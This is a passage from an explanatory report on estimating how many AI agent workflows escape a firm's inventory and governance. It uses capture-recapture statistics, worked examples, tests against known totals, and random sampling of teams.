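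The 62 enterprises were probably not typical, because Reco collected the data through its own platform. Companies that buy such a product may have had more unapproved tools than others, or fewer because they were more careful, so the direction of the bias is unclear. Reco also reports 414 unsanctioned tools per 1,000 employees at small and mid-size firms, though Lagonsin describes telemetry only from large ones. Such rates can make the number of tools at a small firm sound larger than it is, since a firm with 50 employees and only 21 unapproved tools has a rate of 420 per 1,000.

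*Enterprises Are Blind to Two-Thirds of Their Own AI Attack Surface* (2026), by the security company Snyk, has a more serious problem. It says that most security programmes see only about a third of their organisation's AI, but that figure is the share of AI components that are models, which doesn't measure what the programmes see. Virtualization Review's *Snyk Finds Agentic AI Stacks Outgrowing Model Inventories* (2026) gives the underlying numbers. Across about 1.39 million code repositories, Snyk's scans found an average of 0.080 models per repository and 0.241 AI components of all kinds, including models, datasets and supporting tools.

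That ratio compares two definitions of AI, so it would be the same whether a security team had listed every component or none. It also counts components rather than workflows, and one agent workflow may use a model, a database and several tools. Canale and Soulis nevertheless cite the claim as evidence that organisations fail to find most of their shadow AI.

Selection also affects Snyk's data, because the 3,044 accounts belonged to customers that had completed a scan of their AI components. The study's first edition, *2026 State of Agentic AI Adoption* (2026), covered more than 500 customer environments and reported 0.24 models per repository, three times as many as the second. Companies are unlikely to have removed two-thirds of their models in about six months, so the difference probably reflects which customers and repositories each edition covered. Snyk could measure visibility directly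 by asking each customer for its inventory before the scan and reporting the share of detected workflows already listed in it.

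## Estimating the unlisted workflows from overlapping lists

A firm with two incomplete lists of its workflows can estimate how many are missing from both, because the overlap indicates how much each list misses. This method, called capture-recapture, is best known for counting wild animals. Biologists mark the fish they catch, release them, and check what share of a later catch has marks. If a quarter does, the first catch was probably about a quarter of the fish in the lake. Names on lists can take the place of marks. *On the Reliability of Multiple Systems Estimation* (Binette and Steorts, 2021) traces the idea back to an estimate of London's population in 1661. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (Theodoro, 2026) applies it to AI agents, though to single actions missing from logs rather than whole workflows.

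### The two-list estimate

Suppose the example firm scans its account records for agents. After analysts merge duplicates and remove minor workflows, 150 consequential workflows remain. Of these, 90 are among the 240 in the inventory.

| | Found by the scan | Not found by the scan |
|---|---|---|
| In the inventory | 90 | 150 |
| Not in the inventory | 60 | unknown |

Together the lists hold 300 workflows. The inventory contains 90 of the 150 that the scan found, or 60%. If it is just as complete for the workflows that the scan missed, it contains 60% of the firm's total, which must then be 240/0.60, or 400. Writing n₁ for the number in the inventory, n₂ for the number in the scan, m for the number on both lists and N for the total,

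m/n₂ = n₁/N, so N = n₁ × n₂ ÷ m = 240 × 150 ÷ 90 = 400

Statisticians call this the Lincoln-Petersen estimate. It puts 100 workflows on neither list, a number that also comes directly from the table:

on neither list = inventory only × scan only ÷ both = 150 × 60 ÷ 90 = 100

The inventory therefore lacks 60 consequential workflows that the scan found and an estimated 100 that the scan also missed. If none of these 160 is governed, coverage is 180/400, or 45%.

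### Chance error

The Lincoln-Petersen estimate tends to be slightly too high when the overlap is small. Chapman's correction removes most of this bias:

N = (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1) ÷ (m + 1) − 1 = 241 × 151 ÷ 91 − 1 = 399

Doerfler, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Refining capture-recapture methods to estimate case counts in a finite population setting*, give the matching variance:

(n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1)(n₁ − m)(n₂ − m) ÷ [(m + 1)²(m + 2)] = 430

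The standard error is the square root of 430, or 20.7, so an approximate 95% interval is 399 ± 1.96 × 20.7, or 358 to 440. Coverage would then be between 41% and 50%.

This interval extends equally far in both directions, even though an overlap that is too small by chance raises the estimate more than an equally unlikely large overlap lowers it. *Small Sample Inference for Two-way Capture Recapture Experiments* (2023) reviews evidence that the symmetric interval contains the true total less often than it should. Doerfler and colleagues prefer an interval calculated on a logit scale, which runs from 366 to 451 for the firm.

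The difference is small here because an overlap of 90 is large. If only 30 workflows were on both lists, Chapman's estimate would be 1,173, with an interval of about 830 to 1,510. A firm that splits its lists by department can easily have overlaps of only five or ten, and one extra match then changes the estimate a lot.

The interval also accounts only for chance. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) estimated how often files in a computer-checked proof use definitions from other files. With a simple text matcher, the 95% interval was 90,654 to 91,930, but the true number was 74,660. False matches biased the estimate, and a large overlap made the interval narrow.

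### Short-lived agents and inconsistent names

Capture-recapture assumes that the population stays the same while both lists are made. *Estimating the size of the homeless adolescent population across seven cities*, a study in Cambodia, warns that movement during even a two-day count would have inflated its results. Agents can come and go within weeks. Suppose the firm always has 400 consequential workflows but replaces a fifth of them between compiling the inventory in January and scanning in April. The expected overlap falls from 90 to 72, and the estimate rises from 400 to 240 × 150 ÷ 72, or 500. The firm should confirm which inventory entries are still running and scan in the same week.

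Analysts must also recognise when a workflow appears on both lists. The inventory might list it as "supplier invoice matching" while the account records show only "ap-bot-prod-2". If analysts miss 15 of the 90 matches, the overlap falls to 75 and the estimate rises to 480. If they wrongly match ten pairs of different workflows, the overlap rises to 100 and the estimate drops to 360. Matching on an identifier that both lists record, such as the number of the account the agent uses, is safer than matching on a name or a description. Theodoro points out that matching records by what an action did can pair two different actions with the same effect.

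Entries that do not belong on a list cause a similar error. Each minor workflow that analysts leave in the scan by mistake adds 240/90, or about 2.7, to the estimated total, so fifteen would add 40.

### When being on one list affects the other

The estimate of 400 also assumes that the lists are independent, meaning that the scan is as likely to find an unlisted workflow as a listed one. Statisticians measure departures from this with an odds ratio:

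odds ratio = (both × neither) ÷ (inventory only × scan only)

The scan found 90 listed workflows and missed 150, so its odds of finding a listed workflow are 90 to 150, or 0.6. For unlisted workflows the odds are 60 to the unknown number on neither list. If that number is 100, the odds are again 0.6 and the ratio is 1. For any other odds ratio,

on neither list = odds ratio × 100

| Odds ratio | On neither list | Total | Completeness | Coverage if no unlisted workflow is governed |
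|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50 | 350 | 69% | 51% |
| 1 | 100 | 400 | 60% | 45% |
| 3 | 300 | 600 | 40% | 30% |

An odds ratio of 3, at which the scan finds 37.5% of listed workflows and 17% of unlisted ones, is not extreme. Yet the totals in the table span 250 workflows, about three times the width of the interval from 358 to 440. A larger scan would narrow the interval but would not show which row of the table is right.

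Positive dependence, an odds ratio above 1, is more likely for most firms. *On the Estimation of Homogeneous Population Size in a Complex Dual-record System* (2014) distinguishes dependence caused by information passing between the lists from dependence caused by the nature of what they count. The first kind occurs if, for example, the governance team registers whatever the scan finds before anyone compares the scan with the inventory. The firm can prevent this by saving a copy of the inventory before the scan.

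Dependence that comes from the workflows themselves is harder to avoid. An approved product that a whole department uses is easy to register and scan for, while one engineer's script may appear in neither the register nor the scan. Disease registers have the same problem. *Completeness of hepatitis, brucellosis, syphilis, measles and HIV/AIDS surveillance in Izmir, Turkey* notes that doctors are more likely to report severe cases, which would make the estimated total too low and the reporting look more complete than it was.

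Two scanners can also miss the same workflows. *What Prediction Markets Can See* (2026) flagged 49 prediction markets in a sample of 2,000 with a keyword search and 56 with a search by meaning. Since 30 were on both lists, Chapman's formula gives an estimate of 91. The paper does not treat this estimate as the total, because both searches may miss the same markets. Two AI scanners that rely on one catalogue of model providers would have the same weakness.

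Negative dependence makes the estimate too high. In Izmir, researchers could not obtain three and a half months of laboratory data from one hospital, so cases the hospital reported in those months were unlikely to be on the laboratory list. A firm could create the same problem by moving every registered agent to a managed platform that its account scanner does not cover. The scanner would then be more likely to find unregistered agents than registered ones.

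### How differences between workflows hide the total

Dependence can arise even if the scan is equally likely to find listed and unlisted workflows of the same kind. *On the Estimation of Population Size from a Dependent Triple Record System* (2019) explains that two lists become dependent when some items are more likely than others to appear on each. Suppose the firm has 200 workflows in purchased products and 400 in scripts that staff wrote. The inventory includes 90% of the product workflows and 15% of the script workflows, and the scan finds 45% of the product workflows and 15% of the script workflows.

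| | Inventory | Scan | Both | Two-list estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchased products | 180 | 90 | 81 | 200 |
| Staff scripts | 60 | 60 | 9 | 400 |
| All workflows together | 240 | 150 | 90 | 400 |

The firm observed the counts in the last row, which give an estimate of 400, but the true total is 600. Estimating the two kinds separately gives the correct total, 200 + 400 = 600, because the lists are independent within each kind. *Doubly robust capture-recapture methods for estimating population size* (2021) uses the same assumption within groups that share recorded characteristics such as region.

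Separate estimates are less precise. Only nine scripts are on both lists, so Chapman's estimate is 371 scripts, give or take 184. The firm must also have recorded the characteristic that affects whether a workflow is listed. If scripts whose authors want to avoid attention are unlikely to be on either list, splitting by department or tool will not fully correct the error.

Only one of the lists needs to give every workflow the same chance of being found, according to *Generating contingency tables with fixed marginal probabilities and dependence structures* (2023). If the account scan were equally likely to find every workflow, the inventory's bias toward approved products would not matter, however strong it was. A second list made by random sampling has this property by design, but an account scan does not.

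The board may be able to make a decision even if the estimated total is doubtful. The scan has already found 60 unlisted workflows. If no unlisted workflow is governed, the firm can have at most 60 and still meet the board's 70% target. One more on neither list would put the firm below the target, so the board does not need to know whether the total is 350 or 600.

### Three or more lists

A third list can reveal some of the dependence between the other two. Suppose analysts also trace 150 consequential workflows through the firm's network logs, including 30 that are on neither the inventory nor the scan. This brings the total number of known consequential workflows to 330.

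| Lists that include the workflow | Workflows |
|---|---|
| Inventory only | 100 |
| Scan only | 40 |
| Logs only | 30 |
| Inventory and scan | 40 |
| Inventory and logs | 50 |
| Scan and logs | 20 |
| All three | 50 |
| None | unknown |

Log-linear models are the usual way to analyse such a table. They express the logarithm of each expected count as a sum of terms, with a baseline, one term for each list and one for each pair of lists that may be dependent. For workflows on the inventory and the scan but not in the logs,

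log(expected count) = baseline + inventory term + scan term + inventory-scan term

A positive pair term means that the two lists tend to include the same workflows. For workflows on no list, only the baseline remains. With all three pair terms, the model has seven unknowns and seven observed counts, and the solution is

on no list = (100 × 40 × 30 × 50) ÷ (40 × 50 × 20) = 150

where the top of the fraction multiplies the counts for workflows on one list or all three, and the bottom multiplies the counts for workflows on exactly two. The total is 330 + 150, or 480, with a 95% interval of roughly 390 to 680.

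Analysts can get a narrower interval by leaving out pair terms. Three lists allow eight models of this kind, and for the firm the seven simpler ones give totals between 375 and 430. The usual statistical tests reject all seven except the model that leaves out only the inventory-scan term, which gives 430. Many analysts would choose that model because it fits well with fewer terms. But failing to detect a dependence does not show that it is absent, and choosing this model lowers the estimated total by 50 workflows.

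*Partial identification and dependence-robust confidence intervals for capture-recapture surveys* (Sun, Van Baelen and colleagues, 2020) shows how widely the estimates from such models can differ. The study estimated the number of people who inject drugs in Brussels from three sources: a fieldwork survey, records from two treatment centres and records from a crisis shelter. Together, the sources included 306 different people. Comparing only the fieldwork survey with the shelter records gave an estimate of 272, which is below 306, so those two sources must have been positively dependent or their overlap unusually large by chance. Models that used all three sources gave totals from 370 to 880, and the models that gave 688 and 880 fit almost equally well on a standard measure.

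### Minimums and ranges

A firm that doubts all of these models can estimate a minimum instead. The statistician Anne Chao's lower bound uses the number of items found exactly once (f₁) and exactly twice (f₂). For three equally sensitive searches it is

number never found ≥ f₁² ÷ (3 × f₂)

Suppose that three scans find 200 agents, of which 120 appear in one scan, 60 in two and 20 in all three. Apart from chance error, at least 120² ÷ 180, or 80, remain unseen, so the total is at least 280. If every agent were equally easy to find, 80 would be the estimate rather than a minimum, and only about ten agents would have appeared in all three scans. Finding 20 suggests that some agents are easier to find than others, in which case the true total is probably above 280.

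*Improving estimates of pertussis burden in Ontario, Canada 2010–2017* used Chao's bound to estimate the number of whooping cough cases, since doctors are less likely to test for and report mild ones.

To show that it meets a coverage target, a firm also needs a maximum for the total number of workflows. Sun and colleagues calculate both the minimum and the maximum by setting limits on the dependence between lists. If the firm can defend an odds ratio between 1 and 3 for the inventory and the account scan, the total is between 400 and 600. Allowing for chance error widens this to about 370 to 740, which puts coverage between 24% and 49% if no unlisted workflow is governed. The range is wide, but a reader who thinks the odds ratio could be 5 can easily recalculate it.

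The limits placed on the odds ratios need as much scrutiny as any other assumption. In Brussels, limiting the odds ratio for every pair of sources to between 1 and 3 gave a fairly narrow range of 425 to 617 people. But the observed counts fit those limits badly. An odds ratio of at least 1 between the fieldwork survey and the treatment centres requires a total of at least 553, whereas an odds ratio of at most 3 between the survey and the shelter requires a total of at most 409. The range is therefore narrow partly because of a mistaken assumption. Allowing odds ratios up to 10 gave a range of 454 to 1,284. Sun and colleagues recommend reporting results for several limits and saying which ones the researchers prefer and why.

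### The assumption that data cannot test

Adding lists never removes the need for an assumption about the workflows that no list contains. With two lists, the assumption is that the odds ratio between them is 1. With three, the log-linear model assumes that the odds ratio between two of the lists is the same whether or not a workflow is on the third. Among the firm's workflows in the network logs, the odds ratio between the inventory and the scan is (50 × 30)/(50 × 20), or 1.5. The model assumes that it is also 1.5 among workflows absent from the logs. If it is 3 there, 300 workflows are on no list instead of 150, and the total is 630. The firm cannot check this assumption, because calculating the odds ratio among workflows absent from the logs requires the number of workflows on no list.

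Aleshin-Guendel, Sadinle and Wakefield (2021) call this the identifying assumption in *The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation*. They show that models can fit the observed counts equally well and still give totals that differ by any amount. More data of the same kind does not help, since it only makes the observed counts more precise.

Aleshin-Guendel and colleagues use the example of civilian deaths in the 1999 Kosovo war, with 4,400 victims on four lists. They estimated 9,691 deaths by assuming that two lists based on separate refugee interviews were independent. The standard log-linear assumption for four lists gave 16,941. They find the first assumption more plausible because the two interview projects covered similar areas and made no effort to include or avoid each other's witnesses. They could explain that reasoning to a historian, whereas the four-list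 assumption concerns ratios of odds ratios, which are hard to judge from knowledge of the war. But the lower estimate is also sensitive to its assumption, and rises to 12,942 if the odds ratio between the interview lists was about 1.4 rather than 1.

They conclude that researchers who cannot justify any identifying assumption should not publish an estimate. That is a good rule for a single total, but a firm could still report how many workflows it has seen and how the total would change with the odds ratio.

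The method also requires every workflow to have some chance of appearing on each list. Suppose that 60 of the 240 workflows in the inventory use no account permission, so the account scan could never find them. For the other 180, the estimated total is 180 × 150 ÷ 90, or 300. The overall estimate of 400 is then right only if there are 100 workflows without account permissions. If the inventory contains only a fifth of those workflows, there are 300 of them and the firm's total is 600.

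Some workflows could never appear on any list. For example, an agent running on a contractor's own computers may leave no trace in the firm's accounts or network logs. If nobody would think to register it either, the counts on the firm's lists would be the same whether it had ten such agents or a thousand.

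## Tests of overlap estimates where the true count was known

An organisation cannot check an overlap estimate against its own workflows without already knowing how many there are. Researchers can test the method where the total is known, for example from a hidden counter or a full list of a document's errors. The most relevant test for AI oversight is in Theodoro's November 2026 paper, which reports five studies of agent actions that no log had recorded.

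### Counting the actions that no log recorded

Even if engineers make every alteration to a log detectable, they can't tell from the log alone that an action was never recorded. In each of the five studies, the software environment recorded every action in a separate ledger that the estimator never used. Theodoro checked how often the estimator's 95% interval contained the ledger's total. Statisticians call that share the interval's coverage, but "hit rate" avoids confusion with oversight coverage.

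The first four studies used complete logs from which Theodoro deleted lines. In the fifth, the logging system itself lost entries. In each run, two programs replayed recorded agent sessions for about two minutes, carrying out 316 to 353 actions, while two relays passed the logs to storage. In the main set of runs, Theodoro stopped both relays at the same moment and restarted them 15 to 45 seconds later. Three records of the actions remained: the programs' own reports, the receiving server's access log, and the final state of the system, including any messages sent. On average, 6.8% of a run's actions appeared in none of the three.

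The estimator combined the two logs into one list and used the final state as the other, then applied the same two-list formula that produced the estimate of 400 workflows for the example firm. Its median error was 3.9 actions. Counting the distinct actions in all three records was off by 22, and looking for gaps in the logs' sequence numbers was off by 14.

The interval contained the true count in 269 of the 277 usable runs (97%). Theodoro had planned 300 runs but excluded 23 that broke rules set in advance, mostly because an action started late. If those 23 count as failures, the rate falls to 269 of 300 (90%), with a margin of error that extends below the study's pass mark of 90%. Counting them all as failures is probably too harsh, because most of the exclusions coincided with the test laptop going to sleep or running on battery, and 20 of the 23 runs still left a full record. The interval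 contained the true count in 19 of those 20, which would bring the total to 288 of 300, although Theodoro calculated this only after seeing the results.

The runs were also not fully independent, because each replayed 24 sessions from the same pool of 72. Theodoro could not rule out that this overlap would push the lower limit for the hit rate below 90%.

Without the final state, the interval contained the true count in only 10 of the 277 runs, and the average estimate was 54 actions too low. Each outage removed many of the same actions from both logs, so comparing the logs revealed little about what both had lost. The final state instead missed actions that a later action had overwritten or undone. It showed 59.6% of the actions that both logs had lost and 60.4% of the others, so whether it showed an action was nearly independent of whether either log had recorded it.

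The final state showed 81% of actions from the last fifth of a session but only 44% from the first fifth, because early work is more likely to be overwritten. Sessions started at different times, which helped the estimate because an outage caught some of them early and others late. If they had all started together, an outage could have removed mainly early actions, which the final state also tends to miss, and the estimate would have been too low.

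### How the estimate failed

In the first four studies, live agents handled tickets about customer orders or computer infrastructure. When every log line had the same independent chance of being lost and an exact identifier linked the records, the hit rate was about 95%. Each of these changes reduced it:

| Change | Hit rate |
|---|---|
| Matching order records by what the action did | 89.3% |
| Matching infrastructure records the same way | 40.1% |
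| Sending most actions through a tool that no log itemised | 75.9% |
| Making loss 20% more likely for actions that the final state could not show | 18.7% |
| Losing 12 consecutive actions together | 55.9% |

At first, matching by effect seemed to work for the order tickets, with a hit rate of 94%. But that rate came from a single set of random losses, and it fell to 89.3% with 30 new sets. Matching matters most when many items look alike, so a firm with forty similar invoice agents has more reason to insist on exact identifiers than one whose agents all do different jobs.

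The agent did 86% of its work with a tool that ran whole scripts. No log itemised the actions in a script, so a single log entry could stand for dozens of them. Theodoro later gave each action its own record, but if a log then lost all the records from a script at once, the hit rate was only 47%.

Readers could not reliably detect these failures from the output. With the script tool, the average interval grew from 39 actions to 334, which might have made a careful reader suspicious. But when loss was 20% more likely for actions hidden from the final state, the interval barely widened while the hit rate collapsed. When loss was 80% more likely for those actions, the hit rate recovered to 91%, but only because the average interval was about 1,900 actions wide. Moderate dependence was therefore more dangerous than extreme dependence, which produced intervals that were obviously too wide to be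 useful.

Losses in blocks were easier to handle. Theodoro widened the interval according to how much the results varied between sessions, which brought the hit rate back to 95% but made the interval 2.5 to 3 times as wide. If the example firm's interval of 358 to 440 workflows were three times as wide, it would run from 300, the number already found, to about 520.

### Six conditions and their equivalents for workflows

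Theodoro concludes that the estimate is reliable only under six conditions, which someone has to check by reviewing how the logs work. The study counted actions on one test system rather than workflows in a firm, so the checks in the second column are inferences from it.

| Condition for agent logs | Check for lists of workflows |
|---|---|
| No trusted counter already numbers every action | Does every agent need an account or key from one office? If so, count those instead. |
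| An exact identifier links the records | Do the lists share an identifier, such as the agent's account number? |
| At least two logs itemise every route an action can take, and no log loses a whole batch at once | Could every kind of workflow, including contractors' agents, appear on at least two lists, in a row of its own? |
| One record is of a different kind from the others | Does one list rest on different evidence, such as the changes that agents made to files or payments? |
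| That record shows the actions missing from the logs as readily as the rest | Would that list include unregistered workflows as readily as registered ones? |
| The interval allows for losses in blocks | Could a whole department be missing from a list, and is the interval wide enough for that? |

The first condition is a reason to prefer a simple count where one exists, but only if nothing can bypass the counter. In one simulation where 5% of actions bypassed the gateway that numbered them, an estimate based on the gateway's numbers had a hit rate of 0.2%, compared with 93% for the overlap estimate. A firm that counts the keys it has issued would make the same mistake if employees could run agents with their own keys.

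To meet the fourth condition, the firm could start from the results of agents' work. For example, it might review one month's changes to suppliers' bank details, find those made by software, and trace each to a workflow. This could reveal an agent that nobody registered and whose model provider the scanner does not recognise. It would miss agents that only read data or that act in another company's systems.

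The fifth condition is the hardest to meet. In the middle half of the live test's runs, the odds ratio that would have made each estimate exactly right was between 0.83 and 1.29, so the lists were close to independent. But those logs lost actions because a relay was down, which had little to do with what the actions were. Workflows are often unlisted for reasons that also hide them from a scan, so the firm's odds ratio will probably be further from 1 than Theodoro's.

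### Known defects in software documents

Software engineers have used overlap estimates for decades to decide whether a document needs another inspection. Several people read it separately, and the overlap between the defects they find indicates how many remain. Stephen Eick and colleagues ran an early study that is often cited as support for the method, but they did not know the true number of defects. They asked the inspectors whether the estimates seemed plausible, which is a weak test because inspectors do not know what they missed.

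Briand, El Emam and colleagues (1997), in *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections*, tested overlap estimates on documents whose defects were known. Two were teaching examples, one for a cash machine, with 29 defects, and one for a parking garage, with 27. The others were NASA specifications whose defects had been found later in development. NASA software professionals inspected all the documents, and the researchers calculated the estimate that each possible group of two or more inspectors would have produced.

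Most of the estimates were too low. With fewer than four inspectors, none of the six estimators was accurate enough to use, and the best one for three inspectors typically fell more than 27% short. With four or five inspectors, the models that allowed for some defects being harder to find than others had a median error of 5% to 16%. The real shortfall for the NASA documents may have been larger, since some defects could have gone undetected in the later work too.

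An inspector corresponds to one of a firm's lists, but these results do not rule out the two-list method. The inspectors all read the same document in much the same way and were likely to overlook the same subtle defects. Theodoro's estimator did well with what were effectively two lists because the lists missed actions for different reasons. A firm would probably gain more from adding a new kind of list than from adding a third scanner.

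Correcting the estimates afterwards is difficult. Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, also found underestimates and reduced them with a correction based on experience, but they tested it on a text with spelling and grammar mistakes, not on software. *A comprehensive evaluation of capture-recapture models for estimating software defect content* (2000) tried to adjust estimates by the errors made in earlier inspections and found theoretical limits to this approach, which the data confirmed.

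Another approach is to plant known defects and see what share the inspectors find. Mills, an IBM researcher, proposed this in 1972, but critics replied that planted defects are much easier to find than real ones. A firm could likewise plant harmless test agents. If its scans found 80% of them, the scans would probably find a smaller share of the agents that employees had built for themselves.

*Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* (Ahrefors, Thelin and colleagues) concluded that the field had plenty of evaluations but needed experience from practical use. Most of the evaluations tested single estimates. *Confidence intervals for capture-recapture estimations in software inspections* (Thelin, Petersson and Runeson, 2002) pointed out that few had examined intervals, so there is little in this literature to compare with Theodoro's hit rates.

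### The dispute over modern slavery

One fierce argument about overlap estimates is over the number of people in modern slavery in the UK, which nobody knows. The statistician Bernard Silverman, then chief scientific adviser to the Home Office, estimated that there were 10,000 to 13,000 victims in 2013. His estimate was part of the strategy that led to the Modern Slavery Act 2015. One version of the estimate used five lists, from sources such as the police, local authorities and charities, which together named 2,744 potential victims.

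Whitehead, Jackson and colleagues (2019), in *On the unreliability of Multiple Systems Estimation*, criticised how the analysis chose its model. It had included dependence between two lists only if it was statistically significant, as many analysts would. They generated 10,000 data sets with a known total and analysed them in the same way. The 95% intervals contained the true total only 39% of the time. Including dependence terms for all ten pairs of lists raised this to 94%, but for the real data it produced an interval of 6,155 to 20,761, too wide to support the published range.

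The critics' second objection was that the model ignored dependence among three lists at a time. When they allowed for it, a standard selection procedure gave an estimate of 5,552 victims instead of 11,313, and the intervals around the two estimates did not overlap. In simulations where such dependence existed, the intervals from methods that ignored it almost never contained the true number. The critics concluded that researchers should stop trying to estimate the total and track the number of victims observed.

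Vincent, Bales and colleagues (2020) defended the method in *Misunderstandings of Multiple Systems Estimation*. According to Whitehead, Jackson and colleagues (2020), in *Whitehead et al. Response to “Misunderstandings of Multiple Systems Estimation”*, Vincent's group argued that rich countries had no reliable alternative and that the objections would discredit statistical modelling in general. Vincent's group also said that the simulation should have left out the four pair terms that the original analysis found non-significant. That would have been a fairer test of the model Silverman chose, but an analyst cannot know whether the omitted terms are really absent, so the interval should allow for both possibilities.

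Later work partly fixed this fault. Silverman and two colleagues developed an interval that accounts for the choice of model. For the UK data it ran from 9,300 to 14,300, a width of 5,000 victims instead of the original 3,000, and it had a hit rate of 90% in one simulated example. Whitehead and colleagues called it promising but wanted tests on many more examples. The new interval does not address dependence among three lists. Whitehead and colleagues examined that problem by simulating a population with only 648 unlisted victims, a number from a model whose interval ran from 7 to 61,629. Their test shows that overlap estimates can fail badly, but it does not show that the UK estimate was badly wrong.

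Silverman, in *Multiple-systems analysis for the quantification of modern slavery*, acknowledges that a small proportion of the possible models give rather different answers.

Binette and Steorts tested overlap estimates on real slavery data. They took everyone on one list, set that list aside, and used the other lists to estimate how many people were on it. The local authorities' list, for example, had 94 people, 40 of whom also appeared on other lists. Across 11 such tests with data from the UK, the Netherlands and Australia, four methods had hit rates of 60% to 90%, and their estimates were on average about 16% to 41% too low.

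They considered these results highly encouraging but recognised that the test leaves out the hardest cases, because everyone in it is on at least one list and the method is supposed to count people who are on none. They also calculated the error that arises when some people are harder to find than others. If people's chances of appearing on each of two lists average 11%, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the estimate would be only five-ninths of the true total, however large the population. A third list reduces this error, but a fourth, fifth or sixth reduces it little further.

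Official advice has changed too. In March 2020, the UK's Office for National Statistics recommended against repeating the 2014 method because the data sources had changed, the method depended on administrative records and the model had problems. Silverman (2020), in *Understanding the nature of modern slavery in the UK*, agreed that a repeat would probably not allow a meaningful comparison, and described his estimate as tentative and likely to be conservative. Yet the Independent Anti-Slavery Commissioner's *Modern Slavery Prevalence Estimation in the UK* (2025), a review by researchers at Silverman's university, calls overlapping lists the "most cost-efficient and least-biased method" for a national total. It recommends a new estimate every three years.

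The critics were right that the published interval was too narrow, but their alternative has a serious weakness. Referrals of potential victims rose by 36% in 2018, and the Office for National Statistics warned that such increases may reflect greater awareness rather than more slavery. A firm that tracked only the workflows it had found would have the same difficulty, because a better search would raise the count even if the number of workflows stayed the same.

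The 2025 review also recommends that the Home Office stop merging repeat referrals of the same person into one record, because estimating overlap requires knowing who made each referral. For the same reason, a firm that removes duplicate workflows from its inventory should record every source that reported each one.

### Which way the errors run

Overlap estimates tend to be too low when the lists miss the same things. This happened with two logs that shared an outage, with inspectors who read the same document, and with most of the slavery lists. The error can also go the other way. In the first simulation by Whitehead and colleagues, leaving out pair terms made the average estimate of unlisted victims 45% too high.

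If the example firm's estimate of 400 were too low by as much as the averages in Binette and Steorts's tests, the true total would be about 475 to 675, and coverage would be 27% to 38% instead of 45%. The firm should not use those figures as a correction, because its lists may depend on each other more or less than the slavery lists did. Underestimating the total would only strengthen the board's conclusion that coverage is below the 70% target. But a firm whose overlap estimate put coverage at 72% could not be nearly as confident that it had met the target.

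## Searching a random sample of teams

A firm can list the places where workflows could be, such as teams, and thoroughly search a random sample of them. Because it knows each place's chance of being chosen, it can scale up what it finds to estimate the total. Unlike an estimate based on how the firm's lists of workflows overlap, this one doesn't assume that the lists are independent of each other.

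Financial auditors use some of the same reasoning when they look for missing entries. *AS 2315*, the sampling standard of the US audit regulator, the PCAOB, explains that an auditor cannot detect omitted items by sampling the recorded ones and must instead sample from a source that includes the omissions. To look for unrecorded purchases, for example, an auditor can start from later cash payments and check whether the accounts had shown each amount as owed. Similarly, sampling the rows of an AI inventory cannot reveal workflows missing from it.

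### How the search works

The firm needs to sample from a list of units that is nearly complete for reasons unrelated to AI. A payroll list qualifies because employees report missing pay, and a list of cost centres qualifies because accountants must charge every expense to one. A list of business processes, such as paying suppliers, may work better where several teams share the same agents. The firm must assign each workflow to exactly one unit, such as the team whose manager is responsible for its results. Otherwise, a workflow shared by three teams would have three chances of being selected.

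Internal auditors or other outsiders should draw the sample of teams. Managers should not be able to replace a team because it is busy, since busy teams may have automated more of their work. The searchers interview each team about its recurring tasks, go through its accounts, scheduled jobs and contracts, and scan its devices several times. They then apply the firm's written criterion for consequential workflows. Finally, they compare what they found with a copy of the inventory saved before the search. They leave the inventory until last because searchers who start from it may stop once they have found what it lists.

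### Scaling up the finds

Suppose that the example firm has 500 teams and searches 50 of them. It finds 40 consequential workflows, of which 24 are in the inventory and 18 are governed. Each team had a one-in-ten chance of selection, so each find stands for ten workflows:

- total = 40 × 10 = 400
- completeness = 24/40 = 60%
- coverage = 18/40 = 45%

If the search serves as the second list, the two-list formula gives the same total, 240 × 40 ÷ 24 = 400. This formula is useful when the sample happens to contain unusually busy teams. If the 50 teams had 30 listed and 20 unlisted workflows, multiplying their combined total by ten would give 500, but it would also imply 300 listed workflows when the firm knows it has 240. Dividing 240 by the listed share of the workflows found, 30/50, still gives 400.

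With 40 workflows found, a simple 95% interval is about 45% to 74% for completeness and 31% to 60% for coverage. Both intervals are too narrow because the firm sampled teams rather than workflows, and workflows in the same team tend to be alike. Suppose the 40 workflows came from 20 teams with two each, and every team had registered both or neither. The sample would then contain 20 registration decisions rather than 40, and the interval for completeness would widen to 39% to 78%. If every team had also governed both or neither, the interval for coverage would widen to 26% to 66%.

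The total is also uncertain. With two workflows in each of 20 teams, the margin of error is about 130 either way, giving a range of 270 to 530. If the 40 workflows came from ten teams with four each, the margin would be about 210. Halving either margin would require searching about 150 teams.

These intervals are wide, but even 66% is below the board's 70% target. The search also gives the firm a maximum for the total number of workflows, which it could not get from reviews that followed leads.

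### Searching the riskiest teams more often

A simple random draw might include few of the teams whose agents could do the most damage. The firm can sample those teams at a higher rate and weight the results to correct for it. Suppose 50 of the 500 teams can move money, change customer records or alter critical systems. The firm searches 25 of these and 25 of the other 450, so each workflow found counts as 2 in the first group and 18 in the second.

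| | Weight | Found | Listed | Governed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-consequence teams | 2 | 56 | 48 | 36 |
| Other teams | 18 | 16 | 8 | 6 |
| Sum without weights | | 72 | 56 | 42 |
| Sum with weights | | 400 | 240 | 180 |

With the weights, the firm again estimates completeness at 60% and coverage at 45%. If it left them out, it would report 56/72, or 78%, for completeness and 42/72, or 58%, for coverage. The firm also learns that coverage in the high-consequence teams is about 64%. However, the total is less precise, because each workflow found among the other teams now adds 18 workflows to it instead of ten.

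The PCAOB tells auditors to examine every item for which they cannot justify accepting any sampling risk, and to sample only from the rest. Under that rule, the firm might search every team that can release large payments, giving each a weight of 1, and search a random sample of the others.

### When a search finds nothing

Suppose another firm searches 50 of its 500 teams and finds no unlisted workflows. If a share p of its teams had one, the chance of 50 clean searches would be about (1 − p)⁵⁰, which falls to 5% when p is 5.8%. Statisticians approximate this calculation with the rule of three, which puts the upper limit of the 95% interval at about 3/n after n clean searches. Here the limit is 3/50, or 6%, so as many as 30 teams could still have unlisted workflows. The rule doesn't limit how many unlisted workflows each of those teams has.

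The rule would require 300 clean searches to bring the limit below 1%. In a firm with only 500 teams, about 225 are enough because they cover nearly half the teams.

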